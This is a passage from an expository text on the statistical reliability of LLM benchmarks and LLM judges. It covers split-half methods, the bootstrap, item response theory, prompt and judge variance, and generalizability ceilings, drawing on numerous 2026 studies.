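An evaluator can split a benchmark's questions into two sets and check whether the models rank similarly on both. This takes only a single run, and it estimates how much the rankings depend on which questions happened to be chosen. Rerunning the benchmark can't show this because the questions stay the same.

### How to split a benchmark

As with the invented benchmark, the evaluator correlates the models' scores on two random halves of the questions and applies the Spearman-Brown correction for length. She repeats this with new halves and averages the results, because any one split may be unusual. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used 10 random splits for each of five benchmarks, and *FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 for a set of 330 problems. Extra splits take almost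 no computation, since no model has to answer the questions again.

When several questions share a passage, the reliability estimate depends on how they are split. Suppose a reading benchmark has 50 passages with four questions each, and the models' scores have a variance of 25 squared points. Real differences between the models account for 16 of this, passages that happen to suit some models for 4, and luck on single questions for 5. If the evaluator keeps each passage whole, the corrected split-half reliability is 16/25, or 0.64. If she puts two questions from every passage in each half, a passage that suits a model raises its score in both halves. Luck with passages then looks like ability, and the coefficient rises to 20/25, or 0.80. That figure is correct for other questions about the same 50 passages but too high for other passages.

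Sometimes a researcher wants the narrower claim. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) compares LLMs as graders of short answers, and splits the answers to each question between the two halves. Both halves contain every question, so their agreement shows whether the graders would keep their order on new answers to those questions, but not on new questions.

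### Stable rankings from unsteady answers

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models as members of small teams. In each of 240 tasks, a scripted teammate creates a problem, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut or withholding a fact the team needs. The tasks cover eight aspects of teamwork, with 30 tasks each. A model's score counts only the tasks it can solve alone with all the facts. Every model took each test three times with different random seeds, and six models also ran at a higher reasoning setting, so the ranking has 24 entries.

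When Wu and colleagues split the tasks within each aspect of teamwork, the reliability was 0.99. Scores from different seeds correlated at 0.98 or more, but only 80% of the individual tests gave the same verdict with all three seeds.

These figures are compatible because a score averages many verdicts. If a model passes a test with probability p, the chance that three attempts don't all agree is 3 × p × (1 − p). A disagreement rate of 20% implies that the variance of one verdict, p × (1 − p), averages about 0.067. For a score based on 200 tests, the run-to-run error is √(0.067/200), or 1.8 percentage points. At their default settings, the 18 models scored from 19.1 to 76.6, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Run-to-run variation accounts for about 1% of the variance between models, so scores from two seeds should correlate at about 0.99.

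Splits don't have to be random. Wu and colleagues published 160 of the tasks and kept 80 private. The rankings of the entries on the two sets had a Kendall's tau of 0.88, meaning that about 94% of pairs of entries were in the same order on both. They also separated the tasks that came from real records, such as accident reports, from those they had adapted from older benchmarks. Scores on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.99, so the ranking hardly depends on the mix of the two. A random split could not have shown this, because each half would have contained both kinds.

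### Why bootstrap samples are not independent halves

Many evaluators use the bootstrap instead of splitting the benchmark. They draw as many items at random as the benchmark has, allowing repeats, so some items appear several times and about 37% never appear. They then score the models on this sample and repeat the process, often thousands of times.

Chen and colleagues resampled the questions in FrontierMat, a multiple-choice benchmark drawn from current materials research, 10,000 times. Among five general-purpose models, GPT-6-Astra came first in 97% of the resamples. The two GPT-6 models ranked above the other three in 94%.

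GPT-6-Astra led GPT-6-Sol in 97% of resamples, but a direct test found no significant difference between their scores of 53.7% and 51.4%. The two results agree, because if the lead disappears in 3% of resamples, a two-sided test should give a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

Without other information about the two models, GPT-6-Astra would have roughly a 91% chance of outscoring GPT-6-Sol on 330 new problems. This is lower than the 97% from resampling because any luck in the original problems carries over to every resample, while a new set would add luck of its own.

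Correlations between bootstrap samples are too high for the same reason. If the errors on different items are independent,

expected correlation between two bootstrap samples = 1 ÷ (2 − reliability of the benchmark)

If a benchmark has a reliability of 0.80, two bootstrap samples of its questions would correlate at 0.83, which is only slightly too high. With a reliability of 0.50, they would correlate at 0.67. If all the models are equally good, the reliability is zero and independent halves would have an expected correlation of zero, but two bootstrap samples would still correlate at about 0.50.

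*Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stability score for benchmarks. To compute it, they draw 100 samples of questions from a benchmark, rank the models on each, and average Kendall's tau over all pairs of samples. For shortened versions of 15 benchmarks, the score was 0.76 in mathematics, 0.73 in general reasoning, and 0.58 in knowledge and understanding. Qian and colleagues call any score above 0.7 high. A score of 0.58 means that two samples disagree, on average, about the order of 21% of model pairs. Because these samples share questions, separate sets of the same size would probably disagree more often.

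### Ability estimates instead of percentages

A percentage score gives every item the same weight, although some items reveal much more about a model than others. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and entrance tests, estimates each model's ability from which items it got right. Li and colleagues use a version with three numbers for each item:

chance of a correct answer = c + (1 − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − b)))

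Here b is the item's difficulty, and c is the chance that a very weak model gets it right, perhaps by guessing. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Suppose b is 0 and c is 0.25. If a is 2, a model of ability −1 has a 34% chance of success and a model of ability 1 has a 91% chance. If a is 0.5, the chances are 53% and 72%. A correct answer to a more discriminating item is stronger evidence of ability, so it counts for more.

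Two models can therefore have the same percentage of correct answers but different estimated abilities. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, two models both scored 83.3% but had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. The model with the higher estimate had done better on the harder questions, which were also more discriminating. If all questions had the same discrimination and no model could get a question right by guessing, models with equal percentages would always have equal estimated abilities.

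Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of score using the answers of more than 3,000 models from a public leaderboard. They ranked the models on random halves of each benchmark and used the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of scores, to measure how well the rankings agreed.

| Benchmark | Agreement between halves, percentage correct | Agreement between halves, estimated ability |
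|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0.943 | 0.981 |
| ARC | 0.968 | 0.977 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.981 | 0.992 |
| GSM8K | 0.985 | 0.993 |
| HellaSwag | 0.994 | 0.996 |

Ranking models by ability gave steadier results on all five benchmarks, but the improvement was substantial only on WinoGrande. These figures appear to be for half-length tests, and the Spearman-Brown correction for full length would raise WinoGrande's 0.943 to about 0.97.

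Item response theory gives more weight to items that agree with the rest of the benchmark. This alone tends to make the halves more alike, so higher agreement between them doesn't prove that ability is the better measure. Comparisons between different benchmarks are more persuasive. The correlation between rankings on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and rankings on the elementary mathematics part of MMLU was 0.504 when the rankings used percentages and 0.738 when they used abilities. Between MMLU's college chemistry and high-school chemistry questions, the correlation rose from 0.439 to 0.904.

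Models in a long list can also change rank by many places even when the coefficient is this close to 1. Among 3,000 models, a Spearman correlation of 0.994 is compatible with a typical change of about 95 places between the two halves of the benchmark.

### Saturated questions and the strongest models

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. Item response theory shows why its overall reliability can stay high after it has stopped distinguishing them. In the simplest version, where items differ only in difficulty, an item that a model has probability p of answering correctly contributes p × (1 − p) units of information about its ability. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Stanford AIMS Lab uses this to define a separate reliability for each level of ability:

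conditional reliability = 1 − 1 ÷ (information × variance of abilities)

Suppose a benchmark has 100 equally difficult items and the models' abilities have a variance of 1. At a score of 50%, the information is 25 and the conditional reliability is 0.96. At 95%, they fall to 4.75 and 0.79. A new model far above the rest of the panel might score 99%, where the information is 0.99 and the conditional reliability is essentially zero. A single coefficient for the whole panel would mostly reflect the models in the middle.

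Percentage scores on these 100 items show the same loss of precision. The difference in ability between scores of 50% and 84% is the same as between 95% and 99%, but the 34-point gap is more than five times its standard error, while the 4-point gap is only 1.7 times.

Real saturated benchmarks show this compression. Chen and colleagues found that two versions of one Qwen model, one with extra training in materials science, scored 94.8% and 94.9% on MaScQA, a materials science exam, but 36.7% and 55.4% on FrontierMat. But questions too hard for any model are as uninformative as easy ones. All five general-purpose models failed the same 129 of FrontierMat's 330 problems, and all six models in the analysis scored the same as each other on 153. Only the other 177 affect the ranking of those six, although some of the unsolved problems will become useful as models improve.

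Qian and colleagues measure how well a benchmark separates models by dividing the standard deviation of the scores by their mean, then multiplying by the square root of the share of model pairs that differ by more than 2 points. ARC and MATH-500, on which the best models scored 95% and 87%, had low values of 0.11 and 0.16. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had one of the highest at 0.74, partly because dividing by the mean favours hard benchmarks. The formula also ignores the number of questions. AIME 2024 has only 30, so a score of 50% has a standard error of about 9 points, and a 2-point gap between models is well within sampling error.

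Even when a benchmark is not saturated, its top models may score too close together to separate. In the teamwork benchmark, a reliability of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 16 points imply a standard error of measurement of about 1.6 points and a minimum detectable difference of about 4.4. The three best models at default settings differ by less than that, with scores of 76.6, 76.5 and 74.5. Only five of the 17 pairs of neighbours in the ranking differ by more than 4.4 points. The reliability is high mainly because the weakest models score far below the others.

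*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports a starker case, in which the study tests LLM judges instead of the models they score. It describes each judge by an angle and compares how random halves of the items rank the judges. The two rankings correlated at 0.96, 0.97 and 0.74 for three grading criteria. For another criterion, the correlation was about zero, and all 40 judges fell between 85 and 90 degrees. Their angles had a standard deviation of 1.6 degrees, and the judges' error intervals imply a typical error of the same size. Measurement error could therefore account for all the differences between the judges on that criterion.

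### Splitting repeated answers instead of questions

Some researchers split a model's repeated answers instead of the questions. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, studied the effect of putting nonsense words before a question. They collected 20 answers to each question with the nonsense words and 20 without, and calculated how much each question's success rate changed. The overall score usually changed little, but some questions became much harder for a model and others much easier.

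To check whether these changes were more than chance, Zhang and colleagues randomly divided the repeated answers into two halves. For each model, they calculated every question's change in each half and correlated the two sets of changes across questions. The correlation averaged 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.50 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. The Spearman-Brown correction raises these to about 0.84 and 0.67.

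The objects of measurement here are questions, as in the question ICCs of the rerun experiments. A high value means that a model's vulnerable questions tend to be the same ones when the measurement is repeated. It does not mean that other questions would rank the models in the same order.

Zhang and colleagues needed this reliability to interpret the average correlation of 0.00 between different models' profiles on MMLU-Pro. If the profiles had been mostly noise, they would have looked unrelated even if the same questions were vulnerable in every model. But each model's profile had a corrected reliability of at least 0.75, so a true correlation of 0.30 would have appeared as at least 0.22. The lack of correlation therefore shows that the vulnerable questions differ from model to model.

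A benchmark can also rank models well but measure each model's pattern of strengths badly. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) examined how well the confidence of 33 models distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones on MMLU. The models' overall scores correlated at 0.87 between random halves of the questions, but the typical correlation for a model's pattern of strengths across six subject areas was only 0.16. The overall scores could help a user choose a model, but the patterns are too noisy to show in which subjects to trust that model's confidence.

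### Choosing questions that discriminate

An evaluator can save money by dropping items that do little to distinguish between models. A simple measure of an item's discrimination is the correlation, across models, between the score on that item and the score on the rest of the benchmark. Li and colleagues removed items with a correlation below 0.1, along with items that more than 95% of models answered correctly.

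They then chose items separately for each model. After every answer, their program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the next item at random from the five most informative at that level. It stops when the standard error is small enough. On HellaSwag, which had 5,600 items, the program needed 41 items on average, with an average error of 0.157 on the ability scale.

Choosing items greatly reduces the number needed compared with the full benchmark, but the reduction is much smaller compared with a modest random sample. A hundred random HellaSwag items gave an average error of 0.240 in ability and predicted the full percentage score to within 2.4 points, compared with 2.0 for the 41 chosen items. On TruthfulQA, 100 random items predicted the percentage slightly better than 48 chosen ones.

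Discrimination is hard to measure. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) split 102 models into random halves and estimated the discrimination of the same mathematics questions from each half. The two sets of estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.61, which suggests a reliability of about 0.76 for estimates from all 102 models. The estimates also carried over poorly from one language to another. Many benchmarks have results from far fewer models. In FrontierMat, the median discrimination of the 177 usable problems was 0.36, but a correlation of that size from six models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.64 to 0.91.

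Choosing items by noisy estimates favours those that looked good by luck. Wu and colleagues picked 40 of their public tasks to reproduce the full ranking, and the ranking from those 40 had a Kendall's tau of 0.95 with the full one. When they chose tasks using half of the entries and tested them on the other half, tau fell to 0.90. Random sets of 40 tasks reached 0.88, so selecting the tasks barely improved agreement with the full ranking.

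A similar bias affects any attempt to pick out extreme questions. Zhang and colleagues looked at the tenth of MMLU-Pro questions on which the extra words lowered GPT-5.4's score the most. The apparent loss on these questions was 36.8 points when the researchers used the same answers to choose the questions and measure the loss, and 29.0 points when they used separate answers for each step.

To reveal items that happen to suit one set of models, the fresh data must come from other models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a questionnaire whose items the researchers selected using half of each model's runs. Its split-half reliabilities ranged from 0.927 to 0.995 and hardly changed when the researchers recalculated them from the other runs. But the runs were nearly identical, with correlations of at least 0.965, so items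 that happened to suit these 25 models would pass the check just as easily.

Removing uninformative items can also change what a benchmark measures. In the teamwork benchmark, at least 95% of the entries passed 28 tasks, and 26 of those were about resisting unsafe pressure or reporting misconduct. These tasks contribute almost nothing to the ranking, but a company that wants to use one of the models needs to know whether it passes them.

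Some selection rules assume the result that the benchmark is supposed to test. Qian and colleagues treat a question as suspect if a smaller model gets it right and a larger model from the same family gets it wrong. Using this rule and other criteria, they cut their benchmarks to 35% of the original length, and the gap between the best and worst of the 11 models grew from 41 to 77 points. Part of that increase must come from preferring questions on which larger models do better. A question that exposes a real weakness in larger models would be among the first removed. Three models not used in the selection moved by an average of only one place, which is reassuring about the ranking but not about the size of the gaps.

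Item statistics also go out of date. The questions that best separate one generation of models may be too easy for the next. Li and colleagues estimated the properties of ARC's items from models released before May 2024 and used those estimates to test later models. With the strictest stopping rule, the average error in estimated ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they divided the models at random.

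## Experiments that change the prompt or the judge

To check whether spelling scores depend on the words chosen, a teacher can give the class a second list of equal difficulty. Psychologists call two such versions of a test parallel forms. A parallel form of a benchmark might use reworded questions or the same problems with different numbers. An evaluator can also have another judge grade the models' original answers.

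Neither a rerun nor a split of the questions can replace this comparison, because both keep the prompt and the judge the same.

### The same question in other words

In 2024, Sclar and colleagues varied only the format of the prompt and, as Messing reports, found that one model's accuracy differed by up to 76 points between formats. The same year, Mizrahi and colleagues called for evaluators to use many prompts instead of one in *State of What Art?*. They produced about 150 versions of the instructions for each of many existing tasks. People wrote some of the versions and a language model wrote others, and human annotators checked them.

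Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, used these versions to test seven small open models on eight tasks from two benchmarks. In one task the model must say which of two words rhymes with a third, and in another judge questions of cause and intention as a typical person would. For each question, they drew 20 versions at random, shuffled any answer options, and collected 20 answers, plus another 20 to the original wording.

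A model's score on the original wording differed from its average over the other versions by up to 15 points. Chance variation in the answers can't explain gaps of that size, because even on the smallest task, with 146 questions, it would typically produce a gap of no more than 1.3 points.

The direction of the gap depended on the model. On the rhyming task, the original wording lowered the score of one Llama model and raised the scores of a Qwen model and a Gemma model. On the questions about cause and intention, the original wording ranked a smaller model above a larger one in both the Qwen and Gemma families. Both rankings reversed when Jo and Wilson averaged over the versions. A wording that shifted every model's score by the same number of points would not have changed the order, so at least part of the effect is model-by-prompt variance.

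Jo and Wilson point out that the same people usually write all of a benchmark's questions in the same style, so adding questions would not remove the effect.

Their results for single questions are harder to interpret. For each question, they measured the average distance between a model's score on one wording and its mean score over all wordings, and found distances of 10 to 50 points. But they appear to have collected only one answer per wording, at a temperature of 0.9. If a model had an even chance of being right regardless of the wording, it would score either 0 or 100 each time, always 50 points from its average. The measure therefore mixes the effect of the wording with random variation from sampling.

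Jo and Wilson also ran a smaller test on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, with five new wordings of each question. The gaps were mostly smaller, roughly 0 to 8 points for film recommendations and somewhat more for graduate-level science questions.

### New numbers in old problems

In *MGSM-Pro*, Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) changed the questions themselves. They turned 248 school mathematics problems in nine languages into templates with gaps for the names and numbers. They filled in each template several times and tested 18 models on the resulting questions, some of which also contained an irrelevant sentence. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models, averaged over the languages.

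| Model | Original | New names, extra sentence | New numbers | New numbers, extra sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 90.2 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.4 | 83.0 | 72.7 | 71.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.5 | 76.3 | 65.9 | 63.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 79.1 | 75.1 | 74.2 | 71.4 |

Changing names did not lower scores much, even when an irrelevant sentence was added. Changing numbers lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 12.7 points but Gemini 3.0 Pro's by only 4.0. For their ranking, Xu and colleagues changed both names and numbers and added the irrelevant sentence. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from third to seventh, GPT-OSS 120B rose from tenth to sixth, and 14 of the 153 pairs of models changed order.

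The confidence intervals that Xu and colleagues publish imply that a model's score typically varied by only 1 to 2 points from one new set of problems to the next. Yet every model scored at least 6 points higher on the original problems than on the new ones, and one scored 28 points higher. The new sets are therefore nearly parallel forms of each other, but not of the original.

One possible reason is that the models had seen the original problems during training. Another is that the new numbers made the arithmetic harder. In English, 14.8% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to the problems with new numbers contained an arithmetic error, compared with 4.0% of DeepSeek V3's. The test conditions may also have contributed. Xu and colleagues switched off extended reasoning wherever they could, but Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-OSS 120B don't allow this, so those two models could still do some reasoning that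 Gemini 2.5 Flash could not.

### Scores that require success every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) makes parallel versions part of the score. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four, each with an original and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and all the variations in a family.

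The second figure would be lower than the first even if the variations had no effect. If each attempt independently has a 97% chance of success, four attempts will all succeed only 89% of the time, and sixteen only 61%. The drop to 85.8% is useful to a customer who needs a model that never fails, but it doesn't separate sensitivity to the variations from chance differences between runs. Kelly and colleagues also kept an original question only if at least one of five test models had failed it at least once in four tries, so their benchmark overrepresents questions that models answer inconsistently.

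The stricter score spreads the top five models over 12 points, from 80.5% to 92.4%, compared with 2 points on a single try. Its sampling error is also larger, because it counts 136 families instead of 544 questions. The standard error is about 3.0 points at a score of 86%, whereas it would be about 0.7 points at 97% on 544 independent questions.

### Why estimates of the prompt effect differ

Messing found a much smaller prompt effect on MMLU, using 200 questions, four prompt variants, three models, three temperatures and eight repetitions. Together, the terms that involved the prompt made up only 2.7% of the variance of the average score, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four variants. Messing also cites a 2026 study by Romanou and colleagues that found a larger effect, with changes that preserved a question's meaning explaining nearly half of the variance in performance.

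The prompt's measured share of the variance depends heavily on which variants a researcher includes. Messing requires every variant to keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. A fifth MMLU variant did not meet this requirement because it left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses ran on until they were cut off. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt's share from 2.7% to 70%. Excluding the variant is reasonable if the aim is to measure knowledge, since the models may have known the answers. But a developer whose users write such prompts would want to know about the failures.

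The 76-point figure is also a different kind of statistic: the gap between the best and worst formats in an extreme case. Such a gap grows with the number of formats a researcher tries. If a model's scores varied across formats with a standard deviation of 5 points, the expected gap would be about 15 points for ten formats and 25 for a hundred.

An effect's share of the variance depends on how much other error there is. The range of 1.4 points across Messing's four variants suggests a standard deviation between prompts of about 0.7 points. For a model that gets 85% right, sampling 200 questions produces a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a single prompt would contribute only about 7% of the combined variance. With 2,000 questions, the error from the questions would fall to 0.8 points and the prompt's share would rise to about 42%. Two studies could therefore report very different shares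 for the same effect in points.

Models also differ in how much their scores change. Jo and Wilson found gaps of up to 15 points in small models and mostly smaller gaps in GPT-4.1, though they tested the larger models on different tasks with different rewordings. Xu and colleagues found that the scores of more recent models fell less when the numbers changed, but that larger models were not consistently steadier than smaller ones.

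For a ranking, the size of the prompt effect matters less than whether it is the same for every model. Messing's 2.7% doesn't show whether it is, because it concerns the average score and combines shifts shared across models with other prompt effects. Messing cites a 2024 study by Alzahrani and colleagues in which small changes to the order of the answer options moved models by up to eight places on an MMLU leaderboard.

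Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0 does separate the two. The benchmark has 89 command-line tasks for agents, and the data cover 17 models with six scaffolds, which Messing treats as prompt variants. The interaction between models and scaffolds had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, which on its own gives a minimum detectable difference of 9.7 points. The leaderboard's published intervals, which count only variation between runs, distinguish four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing added the variation between scaffolds, the wider intervals distinguished none. However, a scaffold changes far more than the wording of a question, so 3.5 points is probably too high an estimate for rewording alone.

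### Judges on a safety benchmark

The judge was the largest source of variance in Messing's study of AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether a model's responses to hazardous requests are safe. Messing collected four models' responses to 36 requests and excluded three, leaving 141. Three LLM judges rated each response, using five versions of the judging instructions and eight repetitions. The judges rated about 94% of responses safe, and most of the disagreement concerned the rest.

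| Source | Share of the variance of the average rating |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Response, within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Response-by-judge | 16.7% |
| Instructions-by-judge | 12.4% |
| Each remaining source | Below 5% |

The wording of the instructions had almost no effect on its own (less than 0.5%), but its effect depended on the judge. This would happen if a wording made one judge stricter and another more lenient, because the two changes would cancel in the average. The three terms that involve the judge add up to 73%. When Messing left out each judge in turn, the combined share of these terms stayed between 68% and 83%, so the result does not depend on any single judge.

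Messing used these components to predict the error of other designs. Using three judges and three versions of the instructions instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using all five versions and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduce the error by only a further 5%.

The 43.8% reflects how strict the judges are. Strictness matters a great deal for a developer's claim that 94% of responses are safe, but it largely cancels out in a ranking where the same judge rates every model.

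A judge who favours particular models would disturb a ranking, and Messing does not estimate that effect separately. Each item in the analysis is one model's response, so a judge's preference for a model becomes part of the response-by-judge variance. Messing's formula divides that variance by the number of responses, as though all of it would average out over a longer test, but any part that comes from a preference for one model's style would remain.

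Messing also ran an experiment on 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Three judges scored the answers with five versions of the instructions. With 2,000 matches, the usual 95% confidence interval from one judge and one version contained the average over all 15 combinations only 78% of the time. Intervals from smaller samples contained it more often, because extra matches narrow the interval around the result for that one judge and version rather than around the overall average.

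Averaging over judges and instructions also raised agreement with the human votes, from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges gave scores from 1 to 5, and from 68.3% to 69.6% when they chose between two answers.

Developers can take advantage of this kind of error. Messing cites a case in which Chatbot Arena scored 27 private variants of Llama 4 before its release and only the best score became public. By luck alone, the best score among 27 equally good variants will average about two standard deviations above their mean. In the sample of matches, Messing estimates that this luck would add 56 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, if one judge scored the matches with one set of instructions. Averaging over three judges and five versions of the instructions would reduce the gain to 32 points.

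### The single-judge ceiling

Anand estimated how far judges favour particular models. The study tested 42 systems, each combining one of 14 models with one of three prompt configurations. The systems answered open-ended questions from three public benchmarks, MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, and most also answered a set of questions that Anand had chosen for how well it separated systems. Nine LLM judges each scored every answer three times, from 0 to 5, producing about 350,000 judgments.

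Six of the judges were current models from two companies, at three levels of capability. Anand added the other three to study the effect of the judge: a deliberately weak model, an older model of the kind many published papers used, and a second copy of one of the six, run through a different provider.

With the same items and judges for every system, the relative error variance has four parts:

relative error variance = system-by-item variance ÷ items + system-by-judge variance ÷ judges + system-by-item-by-judge variance ÷ (items × judges) + leftover variance ÷ (items × judges × repetitions)

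Only the system-by-judge term is not divided by the number of items. With one judge, adding items therefore shrinks every other term towards zero, and the generalizability coefficient approaches a ceiling:

single-judge ceiling = system variance ÷ (system variance + system-by-judge variance)

For example, if a judge likes one system's style and gives each of its answers 0.2 points more than other judges would, the system's average over a thousand items will also be 0.2 points higher.

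On MT-Bench, Anand found a system variance of 0.044 and a ceiling of 0.600, which implies a system-by-judge variance of about 0.029. The next table shows what different designs would achieve with one repetition, calculated from Anand's variance components. The minimum detectable difference is in points on the 0-to-5 scale.

| Judges | Items | Generalizability coefficient | Minimum detectable difference |
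|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 80 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 30 | 0.71 | 0.37 |

Adding a second judge raises the coefficient here as much as adding 970 items. In the formula, the benefit of adding judges levels off just as the benefit of adding items does, although Anand concludes that only items "saturate". With 30 items, the system-by-item variance would remain however many judges were added, and the coefficient could not rise above about 0.82. This is why Anand calculates that MT-Bench would need 25 judges to reach 0.80 with 30 items, even with three repetitions. At MT-Bench's full length of 80 items, the same variance components imply that about five judges would be enough.

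The ceiling also depends on which judges the evaluator might have used. Anand reports results for all nine judges but treats the six current models as the main panel, because nobody would choose the other three for a real evaluation.

| Item set | Ceiling, all nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Anand's chosen items | 0.746 | 0.929 |
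| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |

With current judges, only MT-Bench remains slightly below the conventional threshold of 0.80. Its 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so the data don't rule out a single current judge reaching 0.80 on MT-Bench. The data also show that a benchmark's ceiling means little unless the researcher says which judges it covers.

If an evaluator always uses the same judge and treats it as fixed, the ceiling no longer applies, but the ranking then shows only which systems that judge scores higher.

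A panel of judges needs different models, because copies of one model agree too closely. Anand found that a second copy of a judge disagreed with the first only 1.4% to 5.0% as much as different current models disagreed with each other. In a separate test of five open models, judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family.

The scoring method can matter as much as the number of judges. For the results above, Anand used one general set of instructions on every benchmark. MT-Bench has its own instructions, a scale from 1 to 10, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. Switching to MT-Bench's method raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 with the same 38 systems, 33 items and eight judges. The number of judges needed to reach 0.80 with 30 items fell from 18 to 3. Anand changed the instructions, scale and reference answers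 together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

In the MT-Bench analysis, a "system" is a model with a particular prompt configuration, and differences between configurations of the same model accounted for 55.7% of the system variance. When the model alone is the object of measurement, the nine-judge ceiling drops from 0.600 to 0.404. It would be lower still in a study that ran each model with only one configuration, because the configuration's effect would then count as error.

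Human judges have a reliability ceiling too. Anand compared LLM judges with people on SummEval, an older set of 100 articles summarised by 16 systems. The system-by-judge variance, relative to the real differences between systems, was 0.07 to 0.13 for LLM judges, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers. This puts the ceiling for a single judge at roughly 0.88 to 0.93 for an LLM, 0.75 for an expert and 0.60 for a crowd worker. The comparison covers only one quality of the summaries on one task, and Anand thinks it probably makes the LLMs look better than they are.

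### Choosing between two answers

In many benchmarks, the judge picks the better of two answers instead of giving a score. Anand tested this method with 12 systems, 24 items and four judges. Each judge compared each system's answer with one from GPT-4o mini four times, twice in each order. Removing incomplete data left 11 systems and 19 items.

The single-judge ceiling rose to 0.986 (95% interval 0.934 to 1.000). Some of the increase comes from the choice of systems, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to much newer models and won between 10% and 87% of their comparisons. Without the models from 2023, the ceiling was still 0.954 to 0.974.

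Anand argues that the improvement is larger than the uncertainty, because even the lowest interval for the pairwise method starts at 0.824, above the scoring method's ceilings of 0.600 to 0.798. That range omits the six current judges, whose results reached 0.929. The pairwise test also used a different panel of systems and only four judges. Pairwise judging probably reduces disagreement, but a fair estimate of the gain would require testing both methods with the same systems, items and judges.

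With one judge, the minimum detectable difference in win rate is 19.1 percentage points for 30 items. Adding items can't reduce it below about 9 points, because the system-by-judge variance remains. The coefficient can still reach 0.986 because the systems' win rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 28 points.

The order of the two answers also mattered. On average, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when the same answer came second. If two systems were equally good, the one whose answer came first would win about 54% of the time. The advantage reached 25 points for one system. Its standard deviation across systems was 7.3 points, though some of that variation was presumably due to chance.

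### Why a stable bias goes undetected

Reliability statistics can't detect a constant bias, such as that of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. If a judge favored whichever answer came first, an evaluator who always put the new system's answer first would find the same advantage in every run, in both halves of the questions and, if other judges shared the bias, with every judge. The evaluator can correct for this bias by running both orders and averaging the results.

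A bias that favours some systems over others can raise the reliability coefficient. Suppose differences in quality between systems have a variance of 64 and the error variance is 16, so reliability is 64/80, or 0.80. If every judge also prefers long answers, and differences in length add another 16 of variance unrelated to quality, the coefficient rises to 80/96, or 0.83, although the scores have become a worse measure of quality.

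LLM judges seem to reward length. On the three public benchmarks, Anand found correlations of 0.21 to 0.25 between answer length and score on the same question, and length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems. Longer answers may sometimes deserve higher scores, so this may not all be bias. On the items Anand chose, which often specify a format or length, the correlation was close to zero.

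Adding judges can make scores more repeatable without making them much more accurate. On SummEval, going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised the coefficient from 0.711 to 0.959. Kendall's tau between the judges' ranking of the systems and three experts' ranking rose only from 0.596 to 0.710, and stopped rising well before the largest design.

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, found a more serious case outside benchmarks. They asked 16 models to rate the quality of teaching from transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons, so the object of measurement was the lesson. The models' ratings agreed with each other much more than with those of trained experts, and were often higher for teachers whose pupils learned less. Combining the models' ratings worsened the match with pupils' learning, even when Hardy and Kim counted only unanimous verdicts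 or gave more weight to models that did well on benchmarks of teaching knowledge.

The choice of model and prompt explained only 15% of the mismatch with pupils' learning. Much of the rest was common to all the models, and Hardy and Kim suspect that the models' similar training data caused it. Part of the disagreement with the experts may have arisen because the experts watched videos of the lessons, while the models read only transcripts. This difference would not have made the models disagree with each other, because none of them had seen the videos.

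## How AI models differ from people as objects of measurement

Psychologists developed reliability statistics for tests given to people. A person remembers a test, can take it only a few times, and belongs to a population that researchers can sample. AI models differ in all three respects, which makes their scores easier to study in some ways and harder in others.

### Memory, practice and version changes

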